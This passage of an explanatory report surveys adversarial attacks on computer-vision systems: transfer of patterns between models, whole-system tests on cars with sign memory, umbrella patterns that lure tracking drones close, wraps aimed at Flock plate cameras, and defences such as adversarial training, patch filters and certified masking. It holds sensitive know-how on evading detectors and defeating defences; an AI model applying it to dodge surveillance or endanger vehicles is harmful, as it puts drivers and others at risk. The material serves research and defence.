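The evidence suggests that models need similar training images, but not the same ones, for attacks to carry over. Szegedy's group fooled networks trained on a different half of the digits, and the surrogates and targets in the tests by Demontis's group shared no training images. But in the example with the two marked pixels, attacks did not transfer even though the training data was identical. Training data determines which patterns a model can learn, and the model's design affects which of them it uses.

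Similarity of architecture is a useful but unreliable guide to whether an attack will carry over. Patterns computed on YOLO models often do poorly on Faster R-CNN, as the difference in architecture would suggest. But in a comparison from Liu's group, a pattern computed on Swin-T, a transformer, fooled convolutional detectors better than one computed on YOLOv3, which is itself convolutional. Gradient similarity predicted this result, since Swin-T's gradients were closer than YOLOv3's to those of the other convolutional detectors in the pool. However, Swin-T used the detection stage of Mask R-CNN, which is closely related to Faster R-CNN, so its similarity to some of the targets may have come from that stage.

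A more specific version of the idea that models learn the same features is that they rely on texture. The title of a 2019 paper by Geirhos and colleagues states that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet are biased towards texture, and Biyu He's tests of more than 200 networks suggest much the same. But a bias that nearly all models share can't explain why a pattern fools YOLOv5 and not Faster R-CNN. For texture to explain the difference, the two models would have to rely on different textures, and none of these experiments measured whether they do. Attacks also transfer when the inputs have no texture. Tramèr and colleagues changed fewer than 10 of 1,000 yes-or-no features that describe Android programs, which reduced a linear malware detector's accuracy to 65% and a neural network's to 72%.

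Gradient alignment is the best predictor of whether an attack will carry over from one given model to another, but it does not explain why the gradients agree. For classifiers, the best-supported explanation is that the models learn the same predictive patterns, since the results with mislabelled images and with the shift between average digits both link transfer to the data. Superposition may explain how those patterns produce similar gradients, though the direct evidence so far comes from artificial networks. For detectors, the evidence is mostly comparisons between a few models that differ in architecture, training data and detection method all at once. A cleaner test would train one detector design on two different sets of images, and two designs on the same set, then compute attack patterns on each resulting detector.

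### Transfer to people

People are built very differently from neural networks, so an attack that also works on people can't depend on a shared network architecture. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues altered images to fool people who had limited time to look. It also describes an experiment in which people saw adversarial images and guessed which label a computer would give. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label well above chance.

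The time-limited result suggests that some of the patterns that mislead networks also affect human vision, at least at a glance. This fits the view that the patterns are in the images and weakens the claim that they mean nothing to people. The result could also have a simpler cause if the alterations contained faint but visible shapes like the ghost digits. The guessing experiment is weaker evidence, because someone can see why a computer might call a picture an armadillo without being tempted to call it one. Neither result implies that a driver with a clear view of an altered stop sign would misread it.

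## Whether fooling the model defeats the whole system

At 30 miles per hour, a car whose camera takes 20 pictures a second and can recognise a stop sign from 40 metres away has about 60 chances to detect the sign. Software combines the results from these pictures before the car displays a warning or brakes. An attack that fools the detector in most of the pictures may therefore not affect what the car does, but the same software can also turn a brief error into a lasting one.

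### Ninety per cent of the frames

Most systems that process video include a tracker, a program that predicts where each object should appear in the next frame and matches new boxes to its predictions. A tracker usually requires several matching boxes before it accepts an object, which filters out isolated false alarms. It also keeps the object for a short time after the boxes stop, so an isolated miss doesn't make it lose the object. Some products also store the result, such as the point on a road where a 25 mph limit begins.

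A person may also review the output, which catches false alarms better than misses because reviewers usually look at what the software has reported. If the detector misses a car and the system saves no record, reviewers have nothing to check. But an operator who watches live video, as Ukraine's drone pilots do, can still see a truck the software hasn't marked.

Suppose a pattern hides the stop sign in 90% of the 60 frames, and the car stores the sign after one clear view. If the frames were independent, the chance of missing the sign in all 60 would be 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2%, so the car would register it on about 998 of every 1,000 approaches.

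Real frames are not independent. The car moves only 67 centimetres between frames, while the print, the light and the detector stay the same, so a pattern that works in one frame will usually work in the next. The table shows how often the car would miss the sign altogether if the clear frames still made up 10% of the total but came at different points in the sequence.

| Where the clear frames fall | Sign missed if one clear frame is enough | Sign missed if the car needs three in a row |
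|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.2% | about 95% |
| Six in a row on every approach | 0% | 0% |
| All 60 on one approach in ten, none on the others | 90% | 90% |

RAND's calculation about a vehicle hidden in 99% of frames belongs in the first row, while Chen's stop signs behaved more like the last. The rule for accepting an object also matters. If errors are random, requiring three consecutive clear frames raises the share of missed signs from 0.2% to about 95%, so a rule that suppresses false alarms can help someone hide a sign.

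### Four cars on a car-park roof

Few researchers have tried these attacks on cars that people can buy. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) raised the question of whether the attacks affect the whole driving system, but did not test a commercial car. Two other groups tested one vehicle each. All five researchers from the 2023 study then took part in a larger trial, which Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) describe in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*.

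The researchers borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They don't identify the cars, but list five candidates, including the Tesla Model 3 and the Toyota Camry. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits, and one both. They reproduced three published hiding attacks that had transferred between models in earlier physical tests, and computed each on YOLOv5 and on Faster R-CNN. This gave 30 combinations of car, sign and attack.

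They drove each combination three times at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, in afternoon sun, starting about 50 metres from the sign. An attack succeeded if the dashboard didn't show the sign when the driver needed it, either before the car passed a stop sign or as it passed a speed limit sign. All the cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Transfer rate in the original paper | Combinations that worked on the cars |
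|---|---|---|
| RP2, the method of Eykholt's group | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The two successful combinations worked in all three runs, and the other 28 never did. Both successes were against stop signs on the car that recognised both kinds of sign. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. The papers' rates also poorly predicted which attack would work, since FTE had the highest rate and failed on every car.

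Three runs are too few to rule out occasional success, since a combination that failed all three could still have a true success rate as high as 63%. However, 84 failures in 84 runs make high rates unlikely in general. The low speed also made the signs easier for the cars to find, because they had up to 22 seconds for each one, compared with less than four at 30 mph. Wang and colleagues overstate the reach of the results when they apply them to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure includes every sale by five brands, but they tested only one model from each of four.

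### A memory for signs

To find out why so many attacks failed, the researchers parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20, 40 or 60 seconds, they drove past the place where the sign had been. Three of the four cars had stored the sign every time. They displayed the speed limit as they passed the empty spot, or kept the stop sign on the display until they had passed it. Ordinary trackers typically keep an object for three seconds at most. The cars couldn't have got the sign from a map, because no map would include a temporary sign on a roof.

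With such a memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to fool the camera during the whole approach, while someone who wants to fake a sign has to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues turn this into two formulas:

hiding the sign = ∏ *hᵢ*^(*d*/(*nvt*))

faking a sign = 1 − ∏ (1 − *aᵢ*)^(*d*/(*nvt*))

The researchers divide an approach of length *d* into *n* equal stretches. In stretch *i*, the attack hides the sign in a share *hᵢ* of frames, or makes a false one appear in a share *aᵢ*. If the car travels at speed *v* and must see a sign for at least a time *t* to store it, each stretch gives it *d*/(*nvt*) chances to do so. If a car has five chances in total and both attacks work half the time, hiding succeeds on about 3% of approaches (0.5⁵), because it must work every time, and faking succeeds on about 97%, because it needs to work only once.

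The researchers didn't try to fake a sign on any of the cars. Their evidence that faking is easier comes from the formulas and from printed attacks they measured outdoors on academic models. With SIB and full knowledge of the model, the formulas give success rates of 45.1% for hiding and 87.6% for faking. On six models not used in the design, the rates are 12.4% and 64.2%. Hiding had looked easier when success was counted frame by frame.

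The next table shows how an attack can do well on average and still fail. All three attackers knew the model, and the figures are the share of frames in which the attack hid a stop sign.

| Distance | RP2 | SIB | FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | 41.8% | 84.6% | 88.9% |
| 5–10 m | 10.0% | 56.6% | 57.1% |
| 10–15 m | 23.8% | 82.0% | 13.6% |
| 15–20 m | 65.4% | 99.2% | 3.1% |
| 20–25 m | 99.9% | 100% | 47.8% |
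| 25–30 m | 100% | 100% | 74.5% |
| Average | 56.8% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| Whole approach, by the formula | 6.6% | 45.1% | 5.2% |

The figures in the last row are much less certain than the rest. The researchers know only that their cars stored a sign after one second, the shortest display they tried, so they average over values of *t* from 0.05 to 1 second. At 30 mph, the formula gives SIB a 70% chance of hiding the sign if *t* is 1 second and a 0.1% chance if it is 0.05. The formula also multiplies the probabilities for the stretches, which assumes that they are independent. If success on one stretch makes success on the next more likely, as it probably does, hiding works more often than the formula predicts and faking less often. That narrows the gap between them, but hiding can't become easier than faking as long as both attacks work equally well in each frame.

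Memory doesn't fully explain the failures on the roof either. The attacks fooled only one car, which had memory, and they all failed against the only car without it. The simplest explanation for many of the failures is that the patterns didn't transfer to the cars' detectors. Memory would then have defeated only the patterns that worked for part of the approach.

A late detection also counts as a failed attack in these results, which makes sense for a dashboard display but not for a car that brakes by itself. RP2 hid the sign almost completely from 20 to 30 metres away and failed mostly at closer range. At 30 mph, a car braking hard needs about 13 metres to stop, plus 7 more if the system takes half a second to react, so one that first detects the sign at 10 metres can display it but can't stop in time. RP2 might therefore succeed against a self-braking car nearly every time, instead of 6.6%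 of the time, unless the detector can recognise the sign from more than 30 metres away, a range the measurements don't cover.

An attack that makes the car misread one speed limit as another would also depend on how the car handles repeated detections of the same sign. If the car keeps the first reading it stores, the attack has to work at long range, but if newer readings replace older ones, it only has to work over the last stretch before the sign.

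### The umbrella and the drone

Tracking can also be the weakness. Many consumer drones can follow a person whom the user marks on the screen. The tracker keeps a picture of that person as a template, searches each new frame for the best match, and draws a box around it. The usual control program keeps the box in the centre of the frame and at its original size, without measuring distance directly. When the person walks away, the box shrinks, and the drone flies forward until the box regains its size.

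Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025), in *FlyTrap*, used an umbrella to exploit this rule. The person being followed opens it and points it at the drone, and a printed pattern makes the tracker draw its box around a small part of the umbrella instead of the person. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall is 150 pixels high from 12 metres away. If the tracker switches to a part of the pattern 0.45 metres high, the box shrinks to 37.5 pixels. The drone restores it to 150 by flying to a distance of

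1,000 × 0.45 / 150 = 3 metres

A drone that locks on to one part of the pattern stops there. To bring it closer, the researchers computed patterns that attract the tracker to smaller and smaller parts as the drone approaches. Each error improves the camera's view of the pattern and makes the next error more likely. By contrast, when a car approaches an altered stop sign, its detector gets a better view of both the pattern and the sign.

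When the attacker had full knowledge of the tracker, two of these progressive patterns brought the drone to within half a metre in every trial. But an experimenter carried the drone by hand, walking forward until the box had regained its size. The four simpler patterns never brought it that close. They brought it to within 9 metres every time, but some trials started from as little as 6 metres.

Xie and colleagues then flew three commercial drones without knowing their software, ten times each:

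| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | – | – | 6 of 10 |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | – | – | 8 of 10 |

In a demonstration, the researchers brought down the DJI Mini 4 Pro with a net gun, which has a range of nine metres. Someone could dazzle the drone's cameras with a projector at six metres, and a person can hit it with the umbrella at half a metre. A recording of the drone's screen shows the tracker's box shrinking on to part of the pattern before the drone descends, so the tracker's error caused the approach.

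This is better evidence of a practical threat than most outdoor tests provide, because the researchers tested unmodified products. The rates are rough, since six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%. Only one of the umbrellas worked on the commercial drones, and it had a simpler pattern that looks like a standing person. The researchers reported no rate for a plain umbrella on those drones.

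An ordinary photograph might have worked as well as a computed pattern. In tests on stored video, the researchers pasted photographs of the tracked person on to the umbrella, and these scored 36.0% on average, compared with 33.9% for the simpler computed patterns and 53.6% for the progressive ones. With a new person in a new place, the photographs scored only 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for the progressive patterns. Flying the same drones against an umbrella printed with a photograph would show whether the computation was necessary.

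### A shirt in Berlin and a Yaris in Las Vegas

Claims about surveillance cameras are harder to check because the public can't see the cameras' software. *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes a demonstration by the artist Simon Weckert. When Koebler held a green and pink shirt in front of himself, the label "PERSON" disappeared from the screen, then came back when he moved the shirt away. Weckert had computed the pattern to fool YOLO, and the demonstration used his own camera, which also ran YOLO.

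Weckert made the shirt in response to cameras that police installed near Kottbusser Tor in Berlin. The police haven't disclosed which model the cameras use, and he says he can't claim the shirt works on them. The demonstration supports only his narrower claim about YOLO. In it, someone held the shirt up in front of the camera instead of wearing it while walking through a square. A camera in a square may record the same person in hundreds of frames, from the front, side and back. If a few detections are enough to start a track, the shirt has to work in nearly every frame.

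Bill Swearingen, an American security researcher, makes a stronger claim. In August 2026, he and the video channel Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with one of his patterns and drove it past a Flock camera at the Def Con hacking conference in Las Vegas. Flock's roadside cameras read number plates and record a vehicle's make, colour and other visible details. According to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota* (2026), the camera recorded the Yaris, but the software didn't classify it as a car. TechSpot quotes Swearingen, who had run about 31 million tests beforehand, as saying, "We proved it was effective."

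The public evidence at that point was a single test on one camera. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that nobody had published an independent audit, the raw logs or a full video. It also says that Swearingen's project, noRecognition, reports tests on eleven models and acknowledges that no single pattern fools them all. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he has beaten every model he has tested and is now looking for one pattern that works on many. These statements fit the transfer experiments, in which a pattern usually worked best on the model it was computed on. Swearingen has a financial interest in the result, since he raised more than $40,000 on Kickstarter for a project that sells patterned clothing.

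Donut Media's video, released a few weeks later, weakens the claim about the car. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock's Cameras* (2026) reports that the camera detected the unwrapped Yaris as a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. According to Swearingen, the camera saves a photograph only if its confidence is at least 75%. With the body wrapped, the camera still detected the car, and at times the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to respond only after the team also covered the windows, which blocked the driver's view.

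The test therefore shows that someone can keep a Flock camera from responding to a car at least once, but not that the computed pattern was responsible. Windows help distinguish a car from other objects, so covering them with plain film might have had the same effect. Even a wrap that usually works could fail at some point during a journey. If each camera missed the car 80% of the time and the errors were independent, the chance of passing ten cameras without a record would be 11%. The true chance is probably higher, because cameras with the same software tend to make the same errors. But a single detection could give the police a photograph of a highly distinctive car.

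### Testing the product instead of the model

A system that needs only one good detection can tolerate misses, but a single false alarm can mislead it. Examples include cars that store detected signs and camera networks that have to log a vehicle only once on its route. Requiring several detections in a row makes a system more tolerant of false alarms but easier to hide from. The drones made the error worse because they acted on it immediately, moving the camera to where the pattern worked better.

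To test an installed product, experimenters need to record its output, which for a Flock camera means checking whether the car and its number plate appear in the operator's database. They could use cars of the same model in a computed wrap, a scrambled version of that wrap, plain film and ordinary paint, with the windows clear so that the cars remain drivable. The cars would pass several cameras at normal speed, in changing order and on different days, because repeated passes in the same light provide little new information. If the database had no record of the car in the computed wrap after 30 independent passes, the experimenters could conclude with 95% confidence that the true miss rate was above 90%. They could attribute the misses to the computed pattern only if the cameras logged the cars in the scrambled wrap and plain film much more often.

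The equivalent test for an automated car would measure where it begins to brake when traveling at the speed limit rather than at 5 mph. For a drone, the test would compare the patterned umbrella with a plain one and with a printed photograph. Experimenters would have to record the software version in both trials and repeat them after an update. Weckert already expects to need a new pattern for each new version of YOLO.

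## Whether training, filtering and extra sensors remove the weakness

An update to YOLO may happen to stop Weckert's pattern from working, but he can then compute a new one. A defence has to keep working after the attacker has studied it. Researchers call an attack designed with knowledge of the defence an adaptive attack, and many published defences looked strong until someone tested them against one.

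### Training on the attacks

Ordinary training looks for the weights *θ* that give the lowest average loss on unaltered images. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry's group proposed, looks for the weights that give the lowest loss after the worst change the perturbation budget allows:

minimise over *θ* the average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max over |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

The program alternates between the two parts. It first holds the weights fixed and runs an attack such as PGD on a batch of images to approximate the maximum. It then holds the altered images fixed and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on them. The next batch needs a new attack because the weights have changed. With ten attack steps, each adjustment takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one, so a day's training takes about eleven days.

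Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. The model learns to ignore faint patterns that had helped it classify them, like the one in the fur in the earlier example of cats and dogs. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same design. The average loss in accuracy was 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten.

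RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks such models by robust accuracy, the share of test images that they still classify correctly under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows three entries as of 2 April 2026 for CIFAR-10, with attacks allowed to change each pixel value by at most 8 brightness steps.

| Model | Unaltered images | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
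| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Best entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry, from 2024, seems to lose only about one point of ordinary accuracy, but its network is larger than the ordinary one in the table and was trained with 300 million synthetic images. The best ordinary classifier in Bunzel's comparison reaches 99.5%. The paper behind the entry, *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), estimates that matching human accuracy on the altered images this way would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 H100 chips. People score only about 90%, because roughly a tenth of the altered images no longer fit their labels.

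None of these figures measures resistance to a patch or a coat of paint. The attacker may change every pixel, but by at most 8 steps out of 255. A white sticker on a black car changes few pixels, but can change each by more than thirty times as much. The models also only classify tiny pictures, so they draw no bounding boxes for an attack to suppress. RobustBench says it began with limits of this kind because researchers have studied them most, and that it plans to add others.

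### Training a detector against patches and clothes

*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, ICCV 2025) adapted adversarial training to physical attacks on detectors. During training, the method places a square patch at random within an object's box and divides it into 64 smaller squares. In the 32 squares where the loss is most sensitive to the pixels, it changes them by up to 64 brightness steps. It also changes the whole picture by up to 4 steps. Half of the objects get no patch, so that the detector still learns what objects normally look like. Each gradient computation is used to update both the attack and the detector's weights, so the method needs close to the same amount of computation as ordinary training.

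The group then attacked the finished detectors with three published methods not used in training: AdvPatch, which is the patch from Thys's group, and AdvTexture and AdvCaT, which cover a simulated person's whole outfit. The group had full access to each detector and computed new patterns against it. The table gives Faster R-CNN's AP for people, in per cent.

| Training | AdvPatch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
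|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| On faint changes to the whole picture | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Without an attack, PBCAT scored 95.4% on the photographs and 92.5% on the simulated people, compared with 96.2% and 86.4% for ordinary training. It therefore reduced accuracy only slightly on the photographs and improved it on the simulated people. An attacker's neck-to-ankle outfits no longer make the detector useless, but they still lower its score by more than 30 points.

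Training on patches alone gave almost no protection against the outfits, with APs of 1.6% and 0.8%. In a version with 16 squares per patch, doubling the side length of the training patches cut the AP under AdvTexture from 50.8% to 24.6%. Li and colleagues suspect that a large pattern with strong colours hides too much of the object for the detector to learn from. If they are right, a developer can't remove the weakness simply by training on vehicles covered in every possible pattern.

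The protection also varies between detectors. Trained with the same method, FCOS scored 26.0% under AdvCaT, and DN-DETR, a transformer, scored 16.8% under AdvTexture. The physical evidence consists of four videos of people in patterned clothes, in which the PBCAT detector found the wearer in most frames. The videos came from the AdvTexture and AdvCaT teams, so the patterns had not been optimized to fool the new detector.

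### Finding the patch and painting over it

Other defences leave the detector unchanged and clean the picture first. A program searches for the patch, fills the suspicious area with black or grey, and passes the result to the detector. LGS detects areas where the pixel values change unusually fast. SAC and NAPGuard use networks trained on examples of patches. NutNet uses a network trained to reconstruct only clean images, so any area it reconstructs badly is suspect.

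Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences on the same images. They computed 94 patches with 13 attack methods on 11 detectors and pasted them into photographs. With patches meant to hide people, the detectors' AP averaged 30.7%. NutNet raised it to 76.5%, PAD to 76.1% and NAPGuard to 75.9%. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, too slow for a moving car, while NutNet takes 71 milliseconds.

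Patch defences can make detectors less accurate on images that contain no patch. According to the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, NutNet lowered the average AP on clean images from 92.7% to 89.4% because it sometimes mistakes background for a patch. NAPGuard barely lowered it. NAPGuard also located patches most accurately, but NutNet protected the detectors better, so how accurately a defence locates patches is a poor measure of how well it protects a detector.

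Patches that look like a photograph of a dog were harder to remove. SAC raised the AP under a more garish patch from 36.6% to 48.8%, but left it unchanged at 73.5% under one of the dog patches. Zheng and colleagues argue that this is because the dog patches differ greatly from the examples that the defences learned from. Many researchers had blamed fine detail that blends into the surroundings, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in fine detail between the two kinds of patch. The dog patches had also done less damage to begin with, so any defence had less to restore.

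The group also printed 30 patches and photographed them from up to nine metres away. Defences that had worked on stored images mostly worked on these photographs too, except PAD, which tended to misclassify people as patches.

### When the attacker knows about the defence

In most of those tests, the attacker computed the patch against the detector and ignored the program in front of it. Li's group computed its patches against both. The table compares the two groups' results for Faster R-CNN, given as AP for people in per cent. The groups used different images and patches, so small differences mean little.

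| Defence | Patches that ignore the defence (Zheng and colleagues) | Patch computed against the defence (Li and colleagues) | Outfit computed against the defence (Li and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 37.3 | 0.2 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| SAC | 65.8 | 57.1 | 0.3 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 64.4 | 2.3 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 72.8 | 39.0 | 0.5 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | 47.0 | 2.2 |

NAPGuard performs best in the first column but loses most of its benefit in the second. LGS does worse than no defence. It detects only abrupt changes, so an attacker can defeat it by making the patch smooth. Jedi, which detects areas with unusually high entropy (a measure of disorder in the pixels), holds up better, perhaps because a patch without such disorder is less effective. None of these defences helps against a patterned outfit.

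In Zheng's adaptive tests, PAD stayed largely effective, but SAC was easy to bypass. The attackers couldn't compute a gradient through the large segmentation model that PAD relies on, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings instead. PAD may be robust, or this substitute attack may just have been weak. Defensive distillation also did well at first because earlier attacks couldn't use its gradients, but Carlini and Wagner later broke it.

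Attackers have a standard way around such an obstacle. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 32. Raising a pixel from 100 to 101 changes nothing, because both round to 96, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can keep the rounding when computing the model's answer but leave it out when computing the gradient. This gradient still points in a useful direction because the rounded picture is close to the original.

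The leaderboard records how far such attacks can lower a model's accuracy. MeanSparse, which adds a filtering step to the leaderboard's best network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack and would have ranked first. An attack designed to get around the filter reduced this to 73.10%, slightly below the network's score without the filter. Bunzel still lists MeanSparse as the most robust model, at 75.28%. Four other defences, published in 2019 and 2020, correctly classify about 90% of unaltered images but between 0% and 1.4% of attacked ones. RobustBench acknowledges that adaptive tests are valuable but says that they take too long and that nobody can standardise them, so it restricts the kinds of model it accepts.

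Rando and colleagues think that evaluation is getting worse. In *Position* (2025), they point out that progress has been slow even on "toy" problems such as small changes to pixels, often because of careless tests. Research has since moved to large language models, where they consider the problems less clearly defined, harder to solve and harder to evaluate. A classifier of small pictures has one right label per image and a fixed limit on how much the pixels may change, so researchers can agree on what counts as a failure. A general-purpose model has no single task to secure. In the attacks on GPT and Claude described earlier, for example, the experimenters needed another language model to judge whether an attack had succeeded. Paint on a car falls between these cases, because the right answer is clear but there is no agreed limit on what the painter may do.

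### A guarantee for small patches

Some researchers have tried to prove that no attack of a certain kind can succeed. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this for attacks on classifiers that use a single square patch. The attacker may know everything about the defence, put the patch anywhere and fill it with any pixels, but the defender must know an upper limit on the patch's size.

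The defence covers parts of the picture with blank squares, or masks, and asks the classifier for a label each time. The masks overlap enough that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. If a patch is *p* pixels wide and successive masks are *s* pixels apart, each mask must be at least

*m* = *p* + *s* − 1

pixels wide, according to *PatchCURE* (2023), a later defence that builds on the method. Take a picture 224 pixels wide and a patch 32 pixels wide, which is about 2% of the area. With masks 33 pixels apart, each must be 64 pixels wide. Six positions in each direction are enough, or 36 masks in all.

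One round isn't sufficient. Suppose the picture shows a dog and the patch makes the classifier answer "cat". The mask that covers the patch gives "dog", but most of the others leave some of the patch visible and may still give "cat". The defender can't go by the majority and doesn't know which mask to trust. The second round settles this:

1. Apply each mask in turn. If all 36 answers agree, output that label.
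2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority. Keep it in place and add every mask in the set as a second one.
3. If all the answers with two masks match that first answer, output it. If any differs, discard it.
4. If no minority answer survives, output the majority label.

The guarantee applies to pictures that pass a test in advance. Without any patch, the classifier must give the right label under every possible pair of masks. Call the mask that covers the patch *m*\*. It hides the whole patch, so the classifier outputs "dog" whatever second mask is added. If all the answers in the first round agree, they must agree on "dog".

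If the answers disagree, suppose one of the minority answers is wrong, such as "fox". One of the masks added in the second round is *m*\*, which removes the patch and changes the answer to "dog", so the defence discards "fox". It discards every other wrong minority answer in the same way. If "dog" is a minority answer, it passes, because *m*\* gives "dog" with every second mask. If "dog" is the majority answer, all the minority answers fail and the defence outputs the majority. The output is therefore "dog" in both cases, whatever the attacker printed.

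On ImageNet, the defended classifier labelled 83.9% of unaltered images correctly, and 62.1% of the images passed the test for robustness to a square patch covering 2% of the picture. No such patch can push accuracy on those test images below 62.1%. But the test requires the correct label, which is unknown when a camera is in use, so it can't confirm that the guarantee covers a particular picture.

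The argument fails at its first step when a whole car is repainted. If the car is 150 pixels wide in a picture 224 pixels wide, a mask that covers all the paint also covers the car, leaving the classifier only the background. Smaller masks leave the car visible but never remove all of the paint, so there is no *m*\*. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, also notes that mask size depends on patch size.

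Certified defences also exist for detectors. In Zheng's tests with one patch per image, two of them raised Faster R-CNN's AP from 43.7% to about 71%, while NutNet raised it to 86.1%. The comparison favours NutNet because the attack was fixed, and a certified guarantee is most useful against an attacker who adapts. ObjectSeeker, one of the two certified defences, needs computation that grows exponentially with the number of patches.

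### Retraining on the new paint

Humphreys predicts that retraining would soon defeat any one design of truck stripes, but neither he nor Brave1 has published detection rates for striped trucks before and after retraining.

The closest measurement for vehicles is the RAND team's radar simulation, in which retraining almost fully undid the effect of small reflectors. But the simulation tested one simple alteration, which the retraining had included.

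An attacker will change the design, so it matters more whether retraining helps against patterns the developer has not seen. Zheng's group retrained three patch detectors on its own collection and tested them on two kinds of patch it had left out. The table gives the average precision (AP) for detecting people, in per cent, before and after retraining.

| Defence | AdvCloak | AdvTshirt |
|---|---|---|
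| SAC | 4.2 → 71.3 | 34.3 → 64.5 |
| Adversarial YOLO | 18.3 → 22.4 | 8.2 → 37.5 |
| NAPGuard | 52.2 → 73.2 | 50.2 → 70.9 |

Five of the six results improved by 20 points or more. The group reports an average gain of 15.09 points across all seven kinds of patch in the test, but much of that comes from SAC's large gain on AdvCloak, and the median gain is 8 points. The choice of training pictures also matters. NAPGuard's AP fell by about 9 points on both kinds of patch when the group retrained it on Apricot, an older and much smaller collection.

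These results make it plausible that a developer who has collected many paint schemes will handle a new one better. But they concern patches on people, and the group retrained the program that looks for patches, not the detector. A patch-finder also relies on the contrast between a patch and the normal surface around it, and a truck striped from bumper to bumper has no normal surface. A developer could test the claim directly by retraining a truck detector on several stripe designs, testing it on a design left out of the training, and counting false alarms on other striped objects.

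Nobody recomputed the patches after the retraining. The test is therefore realistic for the painter, who gets little feedback, but not for an attacker who can download the retrained model and compute new patches against it.

### A second kind of sensor

A thermal camera records heat, and a lidar measures distance by timing laser pulses. Neither records colours as an ordinary camera does, so there is no reason to expect a pattern computed for an ordinary camera to fool them. Zhang and colleagues at RAND recommended combining sensors partly because of this.

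The benefit of extra sensors depends on how the system combines their outputs. Suppose a pattern makes the camera miss 17% of vehicles, a thermal sensor misses 10%, and the errors are independent. Each sensor also raises a false alarm in 2% of empty scenes.

| Rule for reporting a vehicle | Vehicles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Both must agree | 25.3% | 0.04% |

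If either sensor can trigger a detection, hiding becomes ten times harder. Requiring both sensors to agree makes hiding easier than with one sensor, because the attacker needs to defeat only one. A designer who wants fewer false alarms may require agreement and weaken the system against evasion. Many systems instead feed both signals into one network, so no explicit rule shows how much weight the camera gets.

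An attacker can also target the other sensor. Researchers already study patterns meant to fool thermal person detectors, as the 2026 paper on 3D modelling shows. Such a pattern has to change how much heat reaches the camera, which requires insulating or reflective material. A running engine also keeps supplying more heat. Against lidar, an attacker can alter the shape that the laser measures, for example by putting an object on the roof, or fire pulses at the sensor so that it records points that aren't there. These attacks all take more equipment than a printed film. However, an insulated net over a parked truck may change its colour, heat and outline at once, without any computation.

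It is hard to say how much a second sensor would help in practice, because the trials on the Peugeot and in Adelaide used only ordinary cameras. A second sensor also can't do everything a camera does. Lidar can detect the flat plate of a speed limit sign, but the number on it is marked only by colour, so a car that misreads the number has little except a map to check it against.

Defenses are weakest for a vehicle covered entirely in an unfamiliar pattern. Patch-finders have no normal surface to compare it with, and masking the pattern also removes the vehicle. PBCAT is the most promising approach, but Li's group tested it against patterned clothes rather than cars. Zheng and colleagues leave attacks printed on clothes and cars to future work.
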